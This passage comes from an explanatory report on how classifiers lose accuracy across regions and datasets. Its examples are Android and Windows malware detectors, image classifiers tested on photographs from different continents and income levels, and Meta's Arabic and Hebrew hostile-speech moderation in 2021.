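3. The address therefore gets a large weight towards "harmless".
4. The weight also helps in a random held-out test, which has the same mixture of stores.
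5. In actual use, malware on Google Play benefits from containing the address, and a harmless app from a Chinese store starts with a mark against it.

If the malware also comes from Google Play, the address occurs in 60% of each class, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The classifier then has to use other features, which separate the classes less well.

Arp and colleagues trained and tested each detector within a single dataset, so their results show how much easier the mixed dataset is but not how well a detector trained on one dataset would work on the other. A detector trained on Chinese malware might do even worse on Google Play malware than the 84.6% in the table. Neither dataset contains harmless apps from Chinese stores, so the experiment could not measure the false positives that would appear there.

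Part of the difference may also come from Google's checks on apps before publication rather than from shortcuts, since malware that passes those checks may be harder to recognise. OPSEQS, which does not use web addresses as features, lost more than DREBIN. Either the program instructions also reveal the store, for instance through advertising code that is common in China, or Google Play malware really is harder to recognise. A third dataset with both classes from Chinese stores would help to decide between these explanations.

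Arp and colleagues found some sampling bias in 90% of the 30 papers they reviewed from leading security conferences. In their geographical example from network security, a detector trained on attacks that mostly come from one network region may learn that region's address range and nothing about attacks.

### Two collections of Android permissions

Android apps must declare which permissions they want, such as reading text messages or using the camera. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection*, Islam and Khan (2026) trained five kinds of tree-based classifier on these declarations. They used two datasets, PerMalDroid (1,168 apps and 942 permissions) and NATICUSdroid (29,332 apps and 86 permissions). About half of the apps in each are malicious.

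| Accuracy | Tested on PerMalDroid | Tested on NATICUSdroid |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PerMalDroid | 89–90% | 85–87% |
| Trained on NATICUSdroid | 69–73% | about 97% |

The detectors trained on the larger collection did much worse on PerMalDroid, where they caught only 52% to 60% of the malware and flagged 13% to 14% of the harmless apps. Islam and Khan put the loss at 24 to 28 percentage points, measured from the 97% the detectors scored on the larger collection. Some of that loss is because PerMalDroid is harder, since even detectors trained on it score only about 90%. Compared with those detectors, the loss is 17 to 21 points.

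To find the cause, Islam and Khan used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among its input features. The permission to read the phone's identity and call state mattered most in both collections. In NATICUSdroid it mostly indicated malware, but in PerMalDroid it could indicate either malware or a harmless app, depending on the other permissions. The PerMalDroid detector also relied on text-message permissions, and the NATICUSdroid detector on location, camera and storage permissions.

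Of the PerMalDroid malware that a detector trained on NATICUSdroid missed, 59% was closer to a harmless NATICUSdroid app than to any malicious one, measured by how many permissions differed. For the malware it caught, the figure was 6%. Some malicious apps requested exactly the same permissions as a harmless app, so no detector could have distinguished them using permissions alone.

Training on both collections, using the 85 permissions they share, raised accuracy on PerMalDroid from 69–73% to 85–88%. Training on PerMalDroid alone did better, at 91–92%, even though only about 930 of its apps were available for training. On NATICUSdroid, training on both collections was about as accurate as training on NATICUSdroid alone. The improvement therefore came from labelled apps from the collection being tested, and adding apps from the other collection had no measurable benefit.

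A second repair, CORAL, needs no labels from the target. It transforms the source data so that its features vary together in the same way as the target's. For detectors going from NATICUSdroid to PerMalDroid, this added 3.5 to 5 points for four classifiers and nothing for the fifth, a random forest. In the other direction, it raised one classifier from 84% to 90% and lowered the random forest from 87% to 74%. Without labelled target apps, a company could not tell whether CORAL had improved its detector.

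A simpler measure was to use fewer permissions. With only those most closely related to the label in PerMalDroid, the random forest's score fell from 91.4% to 89.9% on PerMalDroid but rose from 82.6% to 87.4% on NATICUSdroid. Three of the other four classifiers also improved on NATICUSdroid. A developer who chose between the two versions of the random forest by their PerMalDroid scores would have picked the one that did worse on NATICUSdroid.

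Islam and Khan do not claim that their results extend to other regions, and it is hard to say what separates their two collections. PerMalDroid comes from several public platforms and research repositories. The malware in NATICUSdroid comes from one research archive and the harmless apps from AndroZoo, so the 97% for training and testing on NATICUSdroid may partly reflect the same kind of shortcut seen with the app stores. The two datasets also list different permissions. Where NATICUSdroid had no column for a permission, Islam and Khan filled in zeros, so a detector trained on PerMalDroid treats an unrecorded permission as one the app did not request.

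### Windows detectors on six collections

With Windows files, researchers can keep the features the same. EMBER, a public collection from 2018, describes each file by 2,381 numbers, and later collections have adopted the format. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used this shared format in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, a study from the Polytechnic of Porto, to test detectors on files from several collections. They trained on EMBER together with BODMAS, which has malware from 2019 and 2020, and then repeated the training with ERMDS added. ERMDS is a 2022 collection full of obfuscated files, whose code has been disguised by packing or rewriting.

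The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1% for their main detector, which uses 384 of the features.

| Test files | Trained on EMBER and BODMAS | ERMDS added |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collections | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM (ordinary malware from 2022) | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| INFERNO (made with attack-simulation tools) | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| SOREL-20M (20 million files, mostly 2017–2019) | 35.5% | 6.0% |
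| ERMDS | 9.4% | used in training |

Training on obfuscated files, which was meant to make the detector more robust, helped on none of the other collections and cut the result on SOREL-20M to 6%, not far above the 1% that random scores would give. Other detectors did better there, but even the best one fell from 54.6% to 25.4%, and Vieira and colleagues picked it after seeing the test results. They suggest that the obfuscated files made each class more varied and narrowed the gap between the two. In the three-country experiment, adding a few foreign files helped a great deal, but the test files came from the same foreign collections. Here the damage appeared on a collection that the added files did not come from.

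Vieira and colleagues attribute the poor results on SOREL-20M to a change in both source and time. Time seems the weaker explanation, because the SOREL-20M files overlap in date with the training files, and performance barely dropped on TRITIUM, which is newer than all of them. The SOREL-20M files are not especially hard to classify either. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detectors trained on that collection catch over 90% of its malware, while the Porto detector caught 14.8%. The cause seems more likely to lie in how the collection was put together, such as the choice of files, the labels or the processing, but the study does not isolate it.

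F1 would have hidden much of this. On SOREL-20M it was still 83.5%, and on ERMDS 83.7%, although the detector ranked a malicious ERMDS file above a harmless one only 55% of the time. If 72% of the ERMDS files are malicious, flagging every single file gives an F1 of 83.5%. (The paper's own table puts the malicious share at 28%, but such an F1 is then impossible for a detector that ranks files so badly, so the two counts are probably swapped.)

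### From the sandbox to customers' computers

Some detectors classify a program by what it does while running. Developers usually train them on recordings from a sandbox, but on a customer's computer the detector has to work from what the program does there. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the difference between the two settings. They used recordings of about a million program runs that an antivirus company had collected in 2018 from Windows computers in over 100 countries. They trained detectors on recordings from a Chinese sandbox, run by Tencent, and an American one, run by VirusTotal.

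At a false positive rate of 1%, detectors caught about 95% of malware in the sandbox they had trained on and about 17% on customers' computers. The 17% is optimistic because Kaya and colleagues chose the detector settings that worked best on the customers' computers. When they chose settings in the sandbox, as a developer without customer data would have to, their best type of detector caught 11% or less. Training on recordings from customers' computers raised detection there to about 49%.

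Both detectors caught less malware in the other sandbox when they used settings chosen in the one where they were trained. The detector trained in the Chinese sandbox caught 95% of malware there and 61% in the American one. The detector trained in the American sandbox caught 93% there and 18% in the Chinese one. These drops may not reflect a national difference, because the programs in both sandboxes came from the same public lists of malicious and harmless files, although the two sandboxes had not run all the same ones.

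The file names in the recordings suggest a different cause. In the Chinese sandbox, 9% of the training programs, all of them malicious, touched a file whose name begins with "SogouExp", apparently part of Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser. No program in the American sandbox touched it, and the few that did on customers' computers were all harmless. Files named after Spotify and Python were similarly misleading in the American sandbox. Kaya and colleagues found over 100 such names and attribute them to the programs installed on each sandbox. Malware that searches or infects other programs presumably touches whatever is installed. A detector that learned to treat the Sogou file as a sign of malware could well flag ordinary software on Chinese computers, where people use the browser.

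The length of a recording also caused errors. Much malware quits if it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short recording, so the detectors learned to treat short recordings as malicious. That works in a sandbox but not on customers' computers, where short recordings are no more likely than longer ones to come from malware.

A good part of the loss comes from a change in the mix of malware, as with the ransomware and banking trojans earlier. Antivirus products first apply quick checks, and only files that those checks cannot settle reach the behavioural detector. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test the same mix of malware families as on customers' computers, detection fell from 93% to 63%, even though the programs still ran in the sandbox. Differences between the recordings probably account for most of the remaining fall, from 63% to 17%.

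Kaya and colleagues tried two ways to improve the sandbox-trained detectors. They resampled the training files to match the malware families on customers' computers, and they trained the detectors to treat both sandboxes' recordings of the same program alike. Together, these changes raised detection from 17% to 22%.

### False positives from one customer's software

The same detector can also behave very differently at two companies in the same city. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) studied a detector for malicious macros, the small programs inside Office documents. On a large general test, it caught 99.65% of malicious documents with a false positive rate of 0.09%. On a second set of 58 harmless documents, it flagged every one. Most of these came from two financial tools that many businesses depend on.

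Raff and colleagues chose the 58 documents because earlier versions of the detector had kept flagging them, so the 100% is not a customer's false positive rate. But the 0.09% understates the problem for a company that uses those tools every day. Raising the threshold enough to clear the documents would have let almost every malicious document through as well. Listing the documents as safe did not help either, because such lists identify a file by a fingerprint of its exact contents, which changes whenever somebody saves the document.

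Raff and colleagues instead let the customer correct the detector. Let x be the numbers that describe a document, w the detector's weights, and w·x the score, with positive scores flagged. For a harmless document, y = −1. After a false positive, the weights change to

w_new = w + τyx, where τ = (1 − y(w·x)) / ‖x‖²

This is the smallest change that gives the document a score of −1, clearly on the harmless side. On average, the corrected detector made 2.5 mistakes on the 58 documents, or 4.3%, because fixing one mistake usually fixed many others.

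The original detector could not learn from single examples, so Raff and colleagues used a weaker one that caught only 58% of malicious documents at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detection rate fell to 28% after the corrections, and resetting the threshold brought it back to 58%. They recommend switching to the weaker detector only for customers who run into such documents.

*Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015) estimates that a false positive rate of 0.1% means about five false alarms a day for every 1,000 computers, with each computer running about five new programs a day. Some of the top false positives were tools used by developers at Invincea, the company behind the detector.

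A high false positive rate in a new country may likewise come from a few widely used local programs, such as tax or payroll software. A company could find these programs and test its detector on them before selling there.

### Time, and what a study has to hold fixed

Malware also changes from month to month. According to Kaya and colleagues, earlier research found that detectors could lose over 50% of their performance in two years. If one country's files are two years newer than another's, the age difference alone could reduce performance as much as many of the drops described so far.

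Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) proposed three rules for splitting data in *TESSERACT*, a study of Android malware detectors.

- Every training file must be older than every test file, as in the six-month test of the three-country detectors.
- The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from that same period. Otherwise age becomes a shortcut, like the date stamp in a file's header.
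- The share of malware in the test must be realistic, since precision and F1 depend on it.

Common collections break the second rule by mixing malware and harmless files from different periods. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) notes that the malware in BODMAS dates from August 2019 to September 2020, but the harmless files go back to January 2007. Its tests on BODMAS therefore leave out harmless files from outside the malware's period. With a proper split over a short period, the effect of time can be modest. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) cites a detector that was trained on one year of files from a newer EMBER collection and caught 94.5% of malware over the following twelve weeks, at a false positive rate of 1%.

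Kaya and colleagues also offer a way to tell a detector's ageing from a change of surroundings. They set a method that detects inputs unlike the training data to reject 10% of the recordings from the home sandbox. On customers' computers, it rejected 53% of the malware recordings and 39% of the harmless ones. When a detector has only aged, mostly malware looks unfamiliar, because harmless software changes more slowly. If harmless programs also look unfamiliar, a change in the surroundings or the recording method is the more likely cause.

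Before a study can put a fall in detection down to geography, it has to keep several other things the same:

- **Sources of the two classes.** In each region, harmless and malicious files should come from the same stores or computers.
- **Collection.** The same product should gather the files in every region, at the same stage of its checks.
- **Dates.** Both regions and both classes should cover the same months, with training files older than test files.
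- **Labels.** The same rule should decide what counts as malware. When Kaya and colleagues left out files that only a few antivirus engines flagged, detection by the detector trained on customers' recordings rose from 49.5% to 66.9%.
- **Measurement.** The features, the software that extracts them and any sandbox should be identical.
- **Threshold.** The study should set it once, on source data, and report both error rates in each region.

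A simple way to check for leftover shortcuts is to test how well a trivial model performs. *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?* (Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) found that single dominant features bias the results in several malware collections, including EMBER, and recommends comparing detectors with a model that uses just one rule. A feature that separates the classes almost perfectly should be examined closely.

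A study can reweight its samples so that each malware family has the same share in the training and test data, and any remaining loss in performance then comes from differences within families. But the mix of families is also part of what distinguishes one country from another, as the Brazilian banking trojans show, so it makes sense to report the loss both with and without reweighting.

The study also needs to test the detector on later malware from its home country. Suppose a detector scores 99% on a random held-out test in its own country, 90% on malware from the next six months there, and 75% on malware from the same six months abroad. Of the 24 points lost between the first score and the last, 9 would have been lost at home too, so they can't be attributed to the change of country.

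Few collections are large enough to meet all these conditions, because each one removes files. Tran and colleagues drew their Android tests from a collection of over 1.5 million apps, but had to give up on a test of change over time for the same kinds of malware because too few suitable apps were left.

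## Image classifiers shown photographs from other countries

The effect of a change of country on classifiers is easier to study with photographs than with malware, because many photographs include the coordinates where they were taken, and anyone can look at a misclassified photograph and see what is unusual about it. Researchers had begun to measure regional differences in image classifiers by 2017. The classifiers in this section name objects and scenes, so none is a safety classifier. Researchers usually measure their accuracy, which here means the share of photographs for which the model's first guess is correct.

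### Where ImageNet and Open Images come from

For years, developers trained image classifiers on two free collections of web images, ImageNet (2009) and Open Images (2016). *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to infer the country of origin for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images, and for a smaller share of ImageNet.

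| Share of located images | ImageNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the located Open Images photographs.

Shankar and colleagues then asked crowdworkers in Hyderabad, India, to find web images that matched given labels and came from a community they identified with. For some labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position), the workers struggled to find any. A network trained on ImageNet often classified their photographs of bridegrooms as chain mail, and some as cloth, academic gowns or vestments. The cause is unclear. When Shankar and colleagues mapped which pixels had most influenced the network, the maps highlighted the man's face in every case they examined, so the embroidery on the wedding clothes may not explain the errors.

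Researchers collected photographs from 15 countries. A network trained on Open Images gave photographs of American bridegrooms consistently high scores for the correct label, while the scores for Ethiopian and Pakistani bridegrooms varied widely. For some other labels, the scores were similar across countries.

The study reports score distributions for a few labels, most of them for people, but no error rates by country. It may also understate the problem, because the workers used web search, and Shankar and colleagues used an image classifier to select the photographs from the 15 countries. A photograph that such software could not recognise was unlikely to be included in the test.

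### Background, object and frequency

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, took the regional difference apart. They treat an image x with label y as a background b and a foreground object f, and assume that the two are independent once the label is known. Then

p(x, y) = p(b|y) × p(f|y) × p(y)

A context shift is a change in an object's surroundings. For example, the surroundings of a running track look different in Asia. A design shift is a change in the object itself, such as the different shapes of mailboxes. Regions also differ in how common each class is. Baseball stadiums are common in American photographs, and monasteries and railway stations are common in Asian ones. A change in class frequency alone would be a label shift, which leaves the accuracy for each class unchanged, while context and design shifts can lower it.

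Kalluri and colleagues compiled two sets of photographs with known locations from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. One set covers 205 kinds of scene and the other 600 kinds of object. They trained the same type of network on either American or Asian photographs.

| Accuracy | American photographs | Asian photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes, trained on American photographs | 56.4% | 36.3% |
| Scenes, trained on Asian photographs | 21.0% | 49.6% |
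| Objects, trained on American photographs | 56.4% | 37.0% |
| Objects, trained on Asian photographs | 40.4% | 60.4% |

(The two American home scores agree to the second decimal, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

The object model trained on American photographs scored 19 points lower on Asian photographs than on American ones, and 23 points lower on the Asian photographs than the model trained on Asian ones. For scenes, the gaps were 20 and 13 points. The 21.0% figure probably exaggerates the effect of geography, because most Asian training photographs of scenes got their labels from Flickr users' tags, whereas the American ones came from an existing labelled collection.

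To remove the effect of class frequency, Kalluri and colleagues built a balanced version of the dataset with 200 to 300 images per class. The drop in accuracy when American-trained models were tested on Asian photographs instead of American ones shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. For scenes, most of the change came from a 6-point rise in accuracy on Asian photographs. For objects, accuracy on Asian photographs rose by only 0.3 points, and the gap narrowed because the model got worse on American ones. Balancing also removed about a quarter of the classes, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the drop has some cause other than class frequency.

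Kalluri and colleagues compared groups of classes rather than measuring context shift and design shift separately. Accuracy fell considerably for animals, which look much the same everywhere but live in different landscapes, and for equipment such as brooms and sewing machines, whose design varies. It fell least for food such as bottled water and ice cream, where neither context nor design changes much. This fits their account, although they judged for themselves which groups had which shift.

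They also tested eight methods of unsupervised domain adaptation, which, like CORAL for the Android detectors, need no labels from the target. Most such methods try to make the network represent source and target photographs in the same way. All eight lowered accuracy for both scenes and objects, in both directions. The best result for American scene models on Asian photographs was 34.7%, compared with 36.3% without adaptation. For objects, the best result was 36.7%, compared with 37.0% without adaptation, and the worst was 25.6%.

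The same methods work well on DomainNet, a benchmark where the image style changes, for instance from photographs to drawings. One likely reason for the difference is that the classes occur in different proportions in America and Asia. Making the two sets of images look alike overall can then make Asian railway stations look more like American baseball stadiums to the classifier.

Pretraining on up to 3.6 billion Instagram images raised accuracy, but networks then trained on American labels still did worse on Asian photographs than networks trained on Asian labels.

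### Photographs taken to order

Flickr's users are disproportionately American, and people choose what to post. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems in *GeoDE* by paying for new photographs. More than 4,500 people in six regions, working through the crowdwork company Appen, photographed 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, fences and dustbins. They were asked to take new, well-lit photographs in which a single object filled at least a quarter of the frame, and Appen's staff checked each submission. The dataset contains 61,940 photographs, spread roughly evenly across regions and objects, and each cost $1.08.

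Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two models on the photographs. They trained one on the matching classes from ImageNet. The other, CLIP, was trained on 400 million captioned images and classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes.

| Accuracy | Europe | Americas | West Asia | Southeast Asia | East Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model | 69.9% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
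| CLIP | 85.8% | 84.4% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

CLIP was much more accurate than the other model in every region, but both did about 7 points worse on African than on European photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues deliberately chose objects likely to look different from place to place, so the gap for an average object may be smaller. For some objects, the differences between regions were much larger. CLIP recognised 88% of European fences but only 60% of African ones, and 95% of stoves in the Americas (here mainly Argentina, Colombia and Mexico) but 67% in East Asia.

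Some regional variation would appear by chance. To estimate how much, Ramaswamy and colleagues took each object's photographs, divided them at random into six groups, and repeated this 500 times. CLIP's accuracy in at least one real region fell outside the range that covered 95% of the random results for 31 of the 40 objects. That count needs a correction, because each object has six chances to fall outside. If the regions were independent, about

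40 × (1 − 0.95⁶) ≈ 11

objects would do so by luck. With a stricter 99.9% range, which allows for testing 40 objects, 21 still fell outside, where luck would produce less than one. The random groups do break up photographs from the same home, since each worker could submit three per object, so they probably vary a little less than real regions would. That is unlikely to account for 21 objects.

Ramaswamy and colleagues next replaced about three-quarters of the ImageNet model's training images with GeoDE photographs. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 86.7% on photographs from Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% on those from Europe. The model was already most accurate on European photographs, so most of the improvement must come from training on photographs taken in the same way as the test photographs. Accuracy rose about 4 points more for Africa than for Europe, and this difference is a better estimate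 of what the regional variety added than Africa's full gain. On Dollar Street, a separate collection of household photographs, average accuracy over 13 shared classes rose from 60% to 69%, although it fell for dustbins and stoves.

### Larger training sets

Later models score higher on GeoDE. In *African or European Swallow?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested 12 public vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, using four-option multiple-choice questions about GeoDE photographs. Every model did worst on the African photographs, scoring 3.3 to 7.0 percentage points lower than on the European ones. The most accurate model scored 91.5% on Europe and 87.6% on Africa.

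Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran the best test of whether more data helps. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, they trained models similar to CLIP on 1, 10 or 100 billion image–text pairs from the web, without filtering by language or quality. They repeated the smaller datasets more times, so all models of the same size used the same amount of computing. The table gives the error rates of the largest model on GeoDE.

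| Training pairs | Africa | Europe | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8.46% | 4.83% | 3.63 | 1.75 |
| 10 billion | 6.56% | 3.53% | 3.03 | 1.86 |
| 100 billion | 6.40% | 3.75% | 2.65 | 1.71 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduces the disparity. The gap between Africa and Europe did shrink in percentage points, mainly because larger training sets reduced errors in every region. More than half of the last narrowing of the gap, however, came from a slightly worse result on Europe. Africa hardly gained relative to Europe. The model trained on 100 billion pairs still makes 1.7 times as many errors on African photographs as on European ones, and the smaller models show no clear trend in this ratio. For CLIP in the original GeoDE test, the ratio was 1.5.

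Wang and colleagues also report significant gains in "cultural diversity" from the largest dataset. Much of this comes from tests in which the model has to guess where a photograph was taken, and a model can improve at that without getting much better at recognising objects. When the dataset grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs, the largest model's error on Dollar Street fell from 59.1% to 53.7% for guessing the location, but only from 48.6% to 47.4% for naming the objects.

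The way developers filter the data also matters. Many keep only images that CLIP scores as matching their captions. When Wang and colleagues filtered their data this way, keeping 5 billion English pairs, the resulting model did better on tests like ImageNet but worse on tests of cultural diversity. Such a filter probably discards many of the photographs that CLIP fails to recognise.

### Income or geography

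A classifier may fail to recognize a stove in Lagos because the stove is Nigerian or because its owner is poor. Dollar Street records each household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for purchasing power, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025). Wang and colleagues report accuracy for four income groups.

| Monthly income | 1 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
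|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 | 32.3% | 34.1% |
| $200–685 | 44.9% | 48.2% |
| $685–1,998 | 58.4% | 62.2% |
| Over $1,998 | 64.5% | 66.1% |

With a hundred times as much data, the largest model improved in every group, but the gap between the richest and poorest homes stayed at 32 points. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict a model's accuracy on new data without having any of that data, also found that better models gained at all incomes on a Dollar Street sample, but gained more in richer homes. Its predictions ranked the models less reliably for poor households (a rank correlation of 0.78) than for rich ones (0.87), so they are less useful for choosing a model where accuracy is lowest.

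The 32-point gap by income and the 2.7-point gap by region come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Dollar Street, the test that shows the income gap, is much harder, and the model gets a third of the photographs wrong even for the richest homes. Some of its errors may also come from the labels. *Culture Affordance Atlas* describes the photographs by what the objects are for, since households can use different objects for the same purpose. If a photograph labeled "stove" shows an open fire, a model that answers "fire" is marked wrong even though the answer is reasonable.

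Neither collection separates income from geography. Dollar Street's income groups mix countries, and the poorest homes are probably concentrated in a few of them. GeoDE's contributors needed a smartphone and an Appen account, so the poorest households are probably missing, which could make the measured gaps between regions too small. Separating income from geography would require comparing homes with similar incomes in different countries, as well as rich and poor homes in the same country. Dollar Street is too small for many of these comparisons because it has 270 topics but a median of 407 images per country, or about one and a half per topic. India, with 4,704 images, might have enough for the comparison within a country.

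Income may not fully explain the differences between regions on GeoDE. In the 2023 test, CLIP did worse on East Asia, where most photographs came from China, Japan and South Korea, than on Southeast Asia, where most came from Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. Japan and South Korea are far richer than any of those three. The largest model trained on 100 billion pairs scored almost the same on East Asia (95.3%) and Southeast Asia (95.2%), but still did worst on Africa (93.6%). Perhaps worldwide web data teaches a model what a Japanese stove looks like because Japanese households post many pictures, but helps much less with homes that rarely appear online.

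## Meta's Arabic and Hebrew hostile speech classifiers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses "hostile speech" classifiers to find hate speech and calls for violence. When fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, it had no such classifier for Hebrew and a single one for Arabic, which has many dialects. Neither problem arose in the malware and photograph studies. The evidence here is also more limited, coming from a review that Meta commissioned, Meta's own updates and press reports about internal documents. These sources report almost no error rates.

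### What BSR found

In September 2021, the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created to hear appeals against its moderation decisions, recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to conduct it. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, read individual cases and examined internal data, then published the results in September 2022 as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (BSR, 2022).

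BSR found both over-enforcement (wrongly removing posts or penalising accounts) and under-enforcement (leaving up posts that break the rules) in Arabic and Hebrew, but in different proportions.

| Finding | BSR's explanation |
|---|---|
| More over-enforcement of Arabic per user | Possibly classifier errors on Palestinian Arabic, and reviewers who did not know the dialect |
| Much more proactive detection of potentially violating Arabic content | In large part the legal rules on terrorist organisations, and the Arabic classifier |
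| More under-enforcement of Hebrew | Largely the lack of a Hebrew classifier and the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff |

Even a classifier that applied Meta's policy on dangerous organisations perfectly would have removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones. American law prohibits "material support" for organisations that the State Department has designated as terrorist. Meta's policy incorporated those designations and also banned praise for the groups. Hamas is on the list and governs Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praising what it did as a government. Palestinians could therefore break the rule with the kind of political comments that Israelis could make freely about their own government, and the penalties were steeper than for most other violations.

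Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the crisis. The number of cases then rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers for either Arabic or Hebrew.

Some errors did not involve classifiers. In one case, an outsourced worker copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid a hashtag that people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

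BSR found no evidence of intentional bias at Meta, but it found unintentional bias, in which Meta's policies and practices affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently from others. In a footnote to its response, Meta (2022) states that publishing the response does not mean Meta agrees with BSR's findings or methods.

### Errors without a classifier

Having a classifier in only one of two languages is enough to produce much of the pattern in the table. As a hypothetical example, suppose people write 100,000 posts in each language, and 1% of the posts in each break the rules. Suppose also that the Arabic classifier detects 80% of the posts that break the rules and wrongly flags 1% of the posts that don't.

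| | Arabic, with a classifier | Hebrew, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 990 of 99,000 | 0 of 99,000 |

In this example, Arabic speakers get all the false positives, and the classifier doesn't protect people attacked in Hebrew posts. This happens even though Arabic and Hebrew speakers behave identically and the classifier has no trouble with any dialect. In practice, the contrast was smaller because user reports, lists of banned terms and human reviewers caught some Hebrew posts and made mistakes of their own.

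A routine check of error rates can easily miss a language that has no classifier, such as Hebrew in this case, because it covers only the classifiers a company already runs. To find such gaps, the company has to list the languages people use in a market and check which of them have a classifier.

Facebook also had gaps in languages other than Hebrew. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021), an Associated Press report on internal documents, describes anti-Muslim hate speech in India that went unflagged because Facebook lacked moderators and automated filters with knowledge of Hindi and Bengali.

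### Palestinian Arabic

Spoken Arabic differs from country to country, and people often write social media posts the way they speak. Posts collected from the whole Arabic-speaking world include few examples of the less common dialects, so a classifier trained on them may miss a local threat or flag a harmless local expression as a threat.

An average over all Arabic posts would barely register the problem. If Palestinian Arabic made up 3% of the test posts and the false positive rate were 4% there and 1% elsewhere, the overall rate would be

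0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 4% = 1.09%

The labels can also hide errors. Meta trains its classifiers on the decisions of human reviewers. If a reviewer who speaks another dialect misreads a harmless Palestinian phrase as incitement, the classifier learns to flag it. A held-out test with labels from the same reviewers then counts the flag as correct. When the classifier sends such a post to a human reviewer, that person may make the same mistake.

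BSR did not establish that any of this had happened. It listed higher error rates on Palestinian Arabic, and the failure to send posts to reviewers who knew the dialect, among the "possible root causes" that Meta should investigate. In its discussion of bias, BSR called the classifiers "likely less accurate" for Palestinian Arabic because the dialect is less common and the labels probably reproduce reviewers' errors, but it gave no measurements. It noted that Hebrew is more standardised and mostly spoken in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers are likely to understand both the language and the context.

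Journalists have reported similar problems from inside the company. According to MPR News, the automated systems and the moderators struggled with Arabic dialects, and Facebook conceded that it had more work to do on Arabic. Schechner and colleagues (2023) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that Meta's tools had struggled with Palestinian Arabic in particular. These reports make BSR's suspicion more plausible, but they do not show how large the effect was or whether it mainly produced false positives or misses.

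### Why nobody outside Meta could settle it

A count of flagged posts says little about errors unless the prevalence of violating posts is known. With prevalence π, detection rate d and false positive rate f,

share of posts flagged = πd + (1 − π)f

Suppose Meta had disclosed that its classifier flagged 3% of posts in the Palestinian territories. If the classifier detected 90% of hostile posts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 2.2% of posts would be hostile and two in three flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others instead, the same 3% would imply that only about 0.6% of posts were hostile and one in six flags was correct.

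BSR could look at individual cases, so it knew that some removals were wrong. But the number of wrong removals per user depends on how much people post as well as on the classifier's false positive rate. Someone who posts twice as much about a war will lose twice as many harmless posts at the same error rate. BSR adjusted its comparison for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but could not adjust it for how often each group broke the rules, because there were no data on that. Meta estimated the prevalence of violations for whole markets, such as the Arabic one, not for individual countries.

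Meta also had no metric for under-enforcement. BSR inferred from internal materials and interviews that Meta under-enforced its rules more on Hebrew content than on Arabic content. It did not publish the figures it had seen because they were not good enough for detailed disclosure.

Testing the dialect hypothesis would require random samples of posts in Palestinian Arabic and in other dialects, labels from people who speak each dialect, and the classifier's output for every post. Outsiders could collect and label public posts, but only Meta had the output. BSR recommended that Meta assess how accurately its machines and reviewers enforced the policy on dangerous organisations in Arabic. Meta replied that it already had "a robust accuracy program" and repeated this in its next update (Meta, 2023). Neither document includes any results from the programme.

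### The Hebrew classifier and the war of 2023

Meta had a Hebrew classifier by the time BSR's review came out. Meta's human rights director, Sissons, announced in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* that the company had launched it after May 2021 and expected it to help significantly when violating content surged. Meta was more cautious in its formal response, noting that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because training takes a lot of text. Civil society groups welcomed the review. A statement carried by IFEX, a network of free-expression organisations, pointed out that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh had been documenting some of the problems for years. The Israeli internet association, ISOC-IL, also complained in its *Call for Action* (2022), published before an election, that Meta was not properly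 enforcing its own rules.

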